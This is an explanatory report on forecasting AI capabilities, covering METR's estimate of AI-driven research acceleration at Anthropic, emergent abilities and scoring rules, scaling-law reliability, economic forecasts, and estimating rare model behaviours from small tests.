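METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether any of this had changed the pace of AI progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computation, hiring and AI use.

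METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

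Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend, but they can't check most of the evidence behind the judgment about its causes. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did so to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which bear on whether the acceleration will last. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

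The doubling matters for policy as well as forecasting. Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

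### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, asked how much AI must be helping researchers if progress has doubled. Cotra's model treats capability as the product of training computation and "compute multipliers", improvements in method that get more out of the same computation. If each had supplied half of past growth, and computation kept growing as before, the multipliers would have to grow three times as fast for overall progress to double. If computation had supplied only a third, they would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

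Finding these improvements takes both labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, research output rises with the square root of labour if computation stays fixed. Doubling output with the same computation takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers who work faster also use up the easiest ideas sooner, so the labour needed is higher still. Cotra roughly estimates it at ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff report informally.

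A tenfold increase here means each researcher gets ten days of work done per day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way. If better models keep raising this figure, progress speeds up again. Cotra says extrapolating this naively leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

The arithmetic magnifies any error in its starting point. If progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, and computation had supplied half of past growth, the multipliers would need to grow 1.8 times as fast, and labour would need to rise by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 9. Both starting points are within the range of METR's alternative analyses. The conclusion also depends on AI being the main reason for the acceleration, and METR's evidence for that is redacted.

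### Two outside checks

Epoch AI's public index shows a much smaller change at the frontier as a whole. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. A straight line through those scores reaches about 172 in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. That is above the trend, but by less than the usual uncertainty in one model's score. If the frontier's pace had doubled in October 2025, the line would have reached about 190 by November 2026.

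This means that a forecaster who doubles the rate for all AI progress because of METR's report is going beyond the public data. METR's estimate could still be right, because it concerns Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and a company that starts behind the frontier can double its pace while the frontier moves only a little faster.

OpenAI's pretraining data, by contrast, show a change in trend. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found a break in February 2026. The logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

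Loss misses much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore make rapid progress in one stage that measurements of the other would miss.

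No sevenfold break has appeared in the capability indices. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch. Until someone tests this, a forecaster can't convert the fall in loss into a faster rise in test scores.

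### A jump, a new pace or a compounding one

The break in OpenAI's loss may have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026. It could then apply all the research accumulated in that time at once, using computing power already set aside for a larger run. If so, the curve is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it will flatten when the backlog runs out. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to account for the break better than this one does.

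The blogger nostalgebraist makes a related case about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but the change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up in a similar way until late 2025, and that speedup took Anthropic to the front. The frontier as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace, as it would be if it had doubled in speed twice. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. If so, its faster pace could continue, but there would be no reason to expect it to double again.

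Alternatively, Anthropic's scores may have jumped once, when it introduced Mythos, a larger class of model than its previous best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support this reading. The unreleased models in METR's data count against it, because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and still needed a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. A jump alone fits poorly, but a jump plus a smaller change of pace fits well. dprkay also notes that one of the Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted favoured an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted.

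One year of data can't show whether a faster gain is a one-off jump, a lasting change of pace or the start of compounding growth. Suppose an index has been rising 15 points a year and stands at 100, then gains 30 the next year to reach 130. A year later it will reach 145 if 15 of those points were a one-off jump, 160 if the pace has doubled for good, and 190 if the pace doubles again. The evidence that the pace has changed at Anthropic is fairly good, but the public evidence that it is compounding consists mainly of METR's judgment about a cause whose details Anthropic has withheld.

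## Sudden jumps on tasks already being tested

A trend line is useful only once a score has begun to move. If scores on a benchmark have stayed near zero for several generations of models, extending the line predicts more scores near zero, which will be badly wrong if the next model does well. Researchers call it emergence when larger or newer models show an ability that was absent, or not visible, in earlier ones. Since 2022 they have disagreed about how much of emergence reflects a real change in the models and how much comes from the scoring rules.

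### Three-digit addition

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as developers train larger models on more data, but specific skills can appear suddenly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and sums make up so little of that text that a model can learn to add without visibly changing the average.

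*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of such cases. It defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The list includes instruction following, one of the skills behind the 2023 bet on agents. In one study, training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at about 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design, so the size at which an ability appears is not fixed.

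Experts can also misjudge why scores stay flat as models grow. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computation, later did better than guessing without the design change they had proposed.

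### A ten-token answer

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these leaps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and a program gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

score = p^10

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Score |
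|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The error rate per token halves from each row to the next, but the score starts near zero and then rises sharply. Extending a straight line through the first two scores gives 21% for the third model, and assuming growth by a constant factor gives an impossible 190%. A forecaster who tracked accuracy per token could have projected another halving of errors and converted it into the correct 35%. The weakest model could also look completely incapable, because it would score exactly zero on a test of 100 questions more than half the time.

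Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they counted only fully correct answers but added many more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the jumps that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% occurred under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit on multiple-choice questions only if the model ranks the correct option highest. Google's LaMDA models had seemed to improve suddenly on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities.

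The scoring rule explains only part of GPT-3's jump in addition. If errors in a three-digit answer are independent, a score of 8% implies that the model gets about 43% of digits right, and a score of 80% implies about 93%. That is still a big gain from one model to the next, but the larger model had 13 times as many parameters, and models of intermediate size might have scored in between.

A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects that progress remains discontinuous on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for possible jumps. The formula divides the total rise in score by the size of a typical step. If four successive models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85/10, or 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump.

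Even when a strict scoring rule explains a sudden jump, that rule may be the one that matters. For example, a ten-digit account number is useless if one digit is wrong.

### A threshold in the loss

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule as an explanation for sudden jumps. They called it incomplete at best, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

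Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 tasks in English and Chinese. On eight tasks, performance improved steadily from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

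Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the exam questions when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they point out that it can improve without the model getting better at the task.

Models of different sizes crossed the threshold at about the same loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar result for small models on an artificial memory task, with one exception among the smallest. This makes forecasting easier once one model has crossed the threshold, because loss is predictable and other models trained on the same data should cross at about the same loss. But scores from models that haven't crossed the threshold don't show where it is.

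### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice scores can be hard to predict even without a threshold, because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over everything else it could write. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and that wrong option 5%. The probability of the right answer doubles, but the score on that question drops from 1 to 0.

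In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely results on individual questions followed training computation, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks, including ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. When they measured only the probability of the right answer among everything the model could write, about 90% of the ARC questions had a correlation with computation above 0.75. When they compared the right answer with the listed wrong ones, the share fell to 40%.

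Switching to the Brier score didn't restore the correlation, and counting correct answers weakened it further. Finer scoring can therefore remove an apparent jump but still leave performance hard to predict. These findings suggest that forecasters would also need to predict how the probabilities that models assign to the wrong options change as the models grow.

### Luck in training

Training starts from random parameter values, so two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can end up with different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points, then tested them on longer sums than those in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

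As the models got larger, the share that succeeded grew gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could have seen a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on luck. The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing scoring rule with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not caused the split.

They found a similar split on MMLU's exam questions. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values 80 times, and retrained each copy on a mix of news text and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored close to 0% because they didn't answer with a letter, as the test requires. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored at about the level of guessing or better. Some of the sudden jump on an exam benchmark may come from learning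 to answer with a letter, while the model's knowledge grows more steadily.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced some jumps to changes inside the models. The study used Pythia, a series of small open language models, with ten training runs for each size and copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies.

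The jump happened when several attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it uses, learned to attend to the right positions. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the last version saved before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten models with 160 million parameters learned it.

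Because the cause was found, this is better evidence of a real jump than a steep curve alone. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. But all these models were tiny by current standards. The largest Pythia model in the experiment had 410 million parameters, and each task required predicting only the next token.

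Nobody knows how much luck affects frontier models, because training one many times would cost too much. If it does affect them, a forecast for a skill on which models still score near zero should give the probability that the next model will have it, as well as a likely score. Forecasts for broad benchmarks should be less affected, because the total score can rise smoothly even if models learn hundreds of small skills abruptly, as long as they learn them at different times.

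### Seeing a jump coming

Researchers can check whether a jump was real after it happens. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when researchers change the metric, the subset of questions and the prompt, and if they can identify a mechanism. These checks come too late to give forecasters the warning they need.

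Finer scoring can reveal progress well before an ordinary test shows any. A tester can give partial credit, as OSWorld 2.0 does, or run the model many more times. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a short test will usually record no successes, but several thousand attempts will reveal the ability. A later rise in the success rate to one in 100 would give the forecaster a trend to extend.

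Some tasks have no obvious finer score, such as writing a program that either passes its tests or fails. Google DeepMind's safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), adds that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after the jump, when they know what to look for. Testing more models can also help. The same paper notes that Wei and colleagues sometimes had only five models across a huge range of computation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto combined the scores of many existing models and could predict abilities that had looked emergent.

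In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to predict a sudden jump using models that still score no better than chance. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a particular task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more examples make it appear in even weaker ones. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, recorded where the ability appeared, and extrapolated to estimate where it would appear without fine-tuning.

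They described performance on a task with a line that is flat at first and then bends upwards:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score it gets by guessing, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, and *A* sets how fast performance then improves. The bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The fit gives values for *k*, *α* and *C*. Setting *D* to the small number of examples in a normal prompt then gives the predicted performance of an ordinary model.

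Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at many stages of training. They then checked its predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had acquired the abilities. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value.

They next left out the best of the small models to see how early they could predict an ability. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, they could do so with about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear. On the two other benchmarks, they needed about half.

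This gives forecasters fairly short warning. The DeepMind paper cites an estimate that computation for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, which would make the warning roughly six months to a year. Pimpale and colleagues cited a slower estimate, that computation doubles every nine months, which would make it about eight to 19 months. Better algorithms would shorten the warning, because developers would reach the same loss with less computation.

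The method also requires training examples and access to the model, which outsiders usually lack for frontier models. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents, because agents have to combine many skills. They applied it to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they couldn't check the prediction because the largest Llama 2 model had only 70 billion.

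### How often scores follow a simple curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a simple curve as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. It is therefore risky to assume a smooth trend on any given task, but sudden jumps were only one of the ways tasks departed from a simple curve.

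The trend can also depend on how researchers run the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, improved smoothly in one group's experiments but changed direction in another's, which used fewer answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues conclude that forecasters have to check for a regular trend in their own setting before relying on it.

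Poorly tuned small models may hide some regular trends. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of larger ones. They tried different combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. With 4 or 16 combinations at each model size, they found no reliable scaling law. With 64, a rough one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate.

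That result concerns loss, which is easier to predict than test scores. Lourie and colleagues review work on test scores and conclude that better metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it.

Average performance over many tasks is much easier to predict. According to the DeepMind paper, Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation needed to train it. Their study supplied the 46 tasks of which only 39% followed a simple curve. This is a good reason to trust projections of a broad capability score more than those of any single test.

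### Approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's approach to safety depends on jumps in capability staying manageable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computation, data and research effort. If so, a developer can extrapolate to the next few models and build safeguards in advance, without preparing for an arbitrarily powerful one.

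The assumption allows some surprises, but not that a model goes from completely incapable to reliably capable at a task in a single step. Surprises must also be rare enough for developers to handle at reasonable cost, and each must be limited to a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still restrict what it can do.

The evidence on the size of jumps is fairly reassuring. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump is no more than 50 percentage points. The DeepMind paper found only a few leaps from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3's on mathematical word problems and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find things that larger models do worse. Both leaps followed an increase in training computation of roughly tenfold or more, which developers rarely make in one step.

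Smaller steps in computation don't prevent every jump, however. Scores on the disguised planning puzzles rose from under 5% to 52.8% in 2024 because of a new training method, not just a larger model. The DeepMind paper argues that new methods could cause a discontinuity but are unlikely to, because thousands of researchers work on separate parts of the problem, so a breakthrough in one part rarely transforms the whole.

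History gives this argument some support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a score had been rising 5 points a year, a sudden gain of 50 points would count as ten years. AI Impacts considers large jumps very rare across technologies and finds no convincing argument that AI will be different, though it treats the question as open.

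Evidence that sudden jumps are limited to narrow sets of tasks comes mainly from broad benchmarks. The DeepMind paper cites a study that predicted total scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU across a tenfold increase in computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That rules out a leap from no ability to mastery on all tasks at once, but total scores could still exceed predictions by 20 points, which is as much as the best score on τ-bench's shop tasks rose in eight months.

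It is less clear how often jumps happen. The DeepMind paper describes them as relatively infrequent, while the 46-task study found that irregular trends were more common than regular ones. These findings are compatible because many irregular trends are not jumps, but neither provides a rate for current frontier models. Most studies also vary a model's size while keeping the same scaffold, so they don't measure the jumps that can occur without new training when users discover a much better scaffold for a model already on sale.

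Approximate continuity also doesn't guarantee that capabilities will arrive on predictable dates. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could rise sharply within a few months and still rise smoothly relative to the research done. The February 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss may be a similar case. If it came from a larger training run and a backlog of research, it was consistent with approximate continuity, but a forecast that extended the earlier trend over calendar time would still have missed it.

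## Abilities missing from the list of observed skills

A forecaster can project every measured skill correctly and still be wrong about AI, because the next models may have abilities nobody measured. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that extrapolating a trend assumes continuity, and so can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Erdil goes further. He expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from tasks it can't do yet, so he thinks extrapolation alone will greatly underestimate how fast and how widely AI will progress. His evidence is a series of lists that looked sensible when people drew them up.

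### Lists from 2013 to 2018

Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, wrote *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016) as a guide to AI for business executives. He said almost all recent progress came from supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples to turn an input into a simple response. His rule of thumb was that AI could probably automate, then or soon after, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, such as spotting suspicious behaviour in a security video.

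Erdil reprints Ng's table of what AI could do and notes that it leaves out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. By 2025 these were the first abilities people thought of. Ng was describing the present and the near future, so judging the table by what happened nine years later is a little harsh. He also said a breakthrough was possible, but he saw no clear path to one and couldn't say what it would add.

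Erdil also quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the computer scientist Michael Osborne, who wrote in 2013 that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer writing rules for every contingency. The quotation misrepresents them somewhat. In the same part of their paper, *The Future of Employment*, they argued that software that learns from data was already spreading beyond rule-based tasks. They even expected programs to eventually learn to write code from large databases of existing code.

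"The Future of Employment" erred in its list of bottlenecks, the kinds of work it expected to resist automation. It listed handling objects in cluttered places, creative work and social interaction. It considered creative jobs safe for decades because nobody could define a good joke or poem clearly enough to program it. Developers later managed without a definition by training models on vast amounts of human writing and then on people's ratings of the models' output.

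Ten years later, Frey and Osborne conceded in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that AI could now handle many online social interactions and creative work that recombines existing ideas. They had rated journalists and software engineers as at low risk. Physical work in unpredictable surroundings was still hard to automate, as they had expected.

Erdil's third example is *Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. It treats AI as a fall in the price of prediction, meaning the use of statistics to fill in missing information. Goldfarb now says he did not anticipate how quickly language and coding, which were not on the book's list of abilities, would become prediction problems. In Justified Posteriors' podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, he recalls that many of the book's examples of disruption were about driving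 and radiology. Self-driving vehicles took much longer than he and his coauthors expected, and there are still plenty of radiologists.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb still defend the idea, arguing in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (2024) that programs that write and draw are also making predictions. This is a fair description of a language model, which predicts the next word. But a forecaster can't use a category that covers driving, radiology, poetry and programming to work out which of them AI will master first. Goldfarb thinks their book should have put more weight on its point that people find unexpected uses for anything that becomes cheap, as when cheap arithmetic led to digital music.

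### How a list becomes an economic forecast

The economist Daron Acemoglu used a list of exposed tasks to forecast growth. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain in productivity from the share of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks. Erdil reconstructs the calculation as follows:

- Language models could help automate about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages.
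- Automation would be worth the cost for about 23% of those tasks, a figure that comes from a study of computer vision.
- It would save about 30% of the labour cost. Labour is about half the total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.

gain = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

That is the total gain over ten years. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on an early draft, Acemoglu's own figure was 0.71%, and it fell below 0.55% once he allowed for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. The blogger would have found a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, which is ten times as much.

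Erdil accepts the figure as an estimate for a technology that amounts to better language models, but objects that it leaves out tasks that AI will learn to do over the decade. Even if AI could help with every task in the economy, the gain would be only 3.5% if the other numbers stayed the same. But those numbers also describe early AI systems. More capable systems would be worth using on more tasks and would save more on each. If AI could help with half of all tasks, half of those were worth automating, and the saving was 30% of total cost, the gain would be 7.5%, about eleven times the original estimate.

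Economists who use the same framework disagree about how much work is exposed to AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) finds that about 42% of jobs are exposed, meaning that AI could automate at least half of their activities. Acemoglu's 20% isn't directly comparable because it is a share of tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, even though research that relied more on computation could double the rate of productivity growth.

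### Starting from the brain

For tasks that AI can't do at all, there is no trend to extend. If the best score on a robotics test has crept up to 2% in four years, a straight line reaches 100% in another 196. Erdil proposes starting from the human brain instead, because it proves that a system with certain resources can do the task. He argues that four things should be enough to build a neural network that can do any cognitive task a person can:

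- Computing power of 10^15 operations per second while it runs, roughly what researchers estimate for the brain.
- 10^24 operations for training, because a person lives for about a billion (10^9) seconds by the age of 30.
- As much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.
- A good enough learning algorithm. It should be much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit that Erdil bases on the size of the genome, and it should take much less than 10^45 operations to find, because physics limits how much useful computation evolution could have done.

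By March 2025 developers had everything on this list for most tasks except the algorithm. The largest training runs had passed 10^24 operations about two years earlier. Erdil therefore asks how much more computation it will take to find the algorithm. He puts the total that people had already spent at between 10^26 and 10^30 operations, and treats every further tenfold increase, up to 10^45, as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Starting from 10^30, there are 15 such increases left. He expects total computation to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which is three of them:

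chance of success by 2030 = 3/15 = 20%

He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong. He then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the AI.

The weakest step is treating every tenfold increase as equally likely. Erdil has no evidence for this distribution, though he calls it conservative, and the answer depends heavily on its upper limit. The limit of 10^45 is the most that evolution could have used, and the search may need far less. With a limit of 10^40 the chance by 2030 is 30%, and with 10^35 it is 60%. The 20% estimate may also be too high, because much of the computation that developers pay for goes into training and running models of known design, which does little to search for a better algorithm.

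The calculation also relies on extrapolation, because its thousandfold increase by 2030 assumes that spending on computation will keep growing about fourfold a year. It gives a date for human-level AI in general, so it doesn't help a forecaster decide what to add to next year's list.

Erdil's argument about the order in which AI will gain skills is more useful. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make animals efficient at seeing and moving, but people have been doing science only briefly and probably aren't very good at it. AI should therefore match people at scientific reasoning before physical work, especially where it has more data to learn from. Other researchers had treated scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist automation by language models. Progress since then supports Erdil's prediction, at least in mathematics. By August 2026, AI systems were resolving century-old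 conjectures every week, according to Michael Dickens, who writes the newsletter Philosophical Multicore.

### New skills without names

Dickens objects to forecasters who assume that AI will get better only at what it already does and call this cautious extrapolation. AI has gained new skills every few years, so he thinks correct extrapolation predicts that it will soon learn to do things it is bad at now.

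Some organisations plan projects in which AI does the part it is good at and people do the rest. Dickens is pessimistic about such projects, especially those that take several years, because AI will probably have learned much of the human part before the project ends. His example is the "LLM whisperers" of 2023, who worked hard to learn how to phrase requests to get the best out of language models. Within a couple of years, models understood ordinary requests well enough that this skill gave people little advantage.

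Dickens admits that he can't say which skills AI will learn next, or even strongly predict that it will learn any. His extrapolation would be wrong if AI went five years without learning a new skill. But almost any new skill would count in his favour, so a forecaster learns very little from it about whether AI will be able to negotiate contracts by 2028.

One way to test the claim is to list things AI can't do, wait, and count how many it has learned. Writing the list first matters because people remember the skills AI learned and forget those it didn't. Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks from 2013 are such a list. Ten years later, AI had made major progress in creative work and social interaction, but not in physical work in unpredictable surroundings. This supports Dickens's general point, although three broad categories are far too few to estimate a rate.

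The advice about projects is sounder than the forecast because a planner doesn't need to know which skill AI will gain next. If AI has a 20% chance each year of learning to do the human part of a project, it has a 49% chance of learning it within three years. The same reasoning is an argument against plans that count on a particular new skill. Dickens wouldn't be surprised if robots were better electricians than the best humans by 2029, but people who made plans around self-driving trucks in 2018 had to wait a long time. In both cases, it is safer to work in short stages and divide the work between people and AI again at each one.

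### Where unlisted abilities come from

New training methods have produced the most important surprises, and reasoning models are the main recent example. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The models pick up useful habits, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that isn't working, even if nobody has demonstrated them. They can then use more computation to get a better answer to a hard question, an ability that few lists of skills from 2023 would have included.

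Erdil's main evidence that abilities appear suddenly is a plot of how much this extra thinking improved models' mathematics. But language models could already do some mathematics, and researchers were testing it. A forecaster surprised by the improvement had misjudged how fast a known skill would improve, rather than left a skill off the list. The plot is good evidence that a new method can break a trend, but weaker evidence that it can create an ability models completely lacked.

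Scaffolds can add abilities to a model without new training. A language model on its own can't run a program, look up today's news or remember last week's work. Software that runs its code, searches the web and saves its notes lets it do all three.

New abilities can also come from combining known skills. Suppose a job requires five skills, and an AI succeeds at each 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the job 33% of the time. If its success rate on each skill rises to 95%, it will complete the job 77% of the time. A forecaster who tracks all five skills can predict this improvement.

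Now suppose the job also requires a sixth skill that nobody has measured, such as noticing one's own mistakes, and the AI succeeds at it only 20% of the time. Its success rate on the job will rise from 7% to 15%, far below the forecast. If developers then raise the sixth skill to 90%, the rate will rise to 70% with no change in any of the measured skills. Testing the AI on the whole job would show how far off the forecast was, but not which skill was missing.

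### Behaviours too rare for a small test

Some behaviours are missing from the list because they are too rare for testers to have seen. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests before release, but users then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate from the small test how the model will behave at the larger scale.

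A model's answers vary, so a request for dangerous information that it refuses today might succeed once in a thousand tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. A larger set of requests will usually include one with a higher probability, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the set grows.

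If *p* is the highest elicitation probability to expect among *n* requests, their rule is:

−log(−log p) = a × log n + c

The constants *a* and *c* come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in 1,000 tries (10^−3) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 100 (10^−2). The exponent has shrunk by a third. Under the rule, it should shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst of 10,000 requests should then succeed 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

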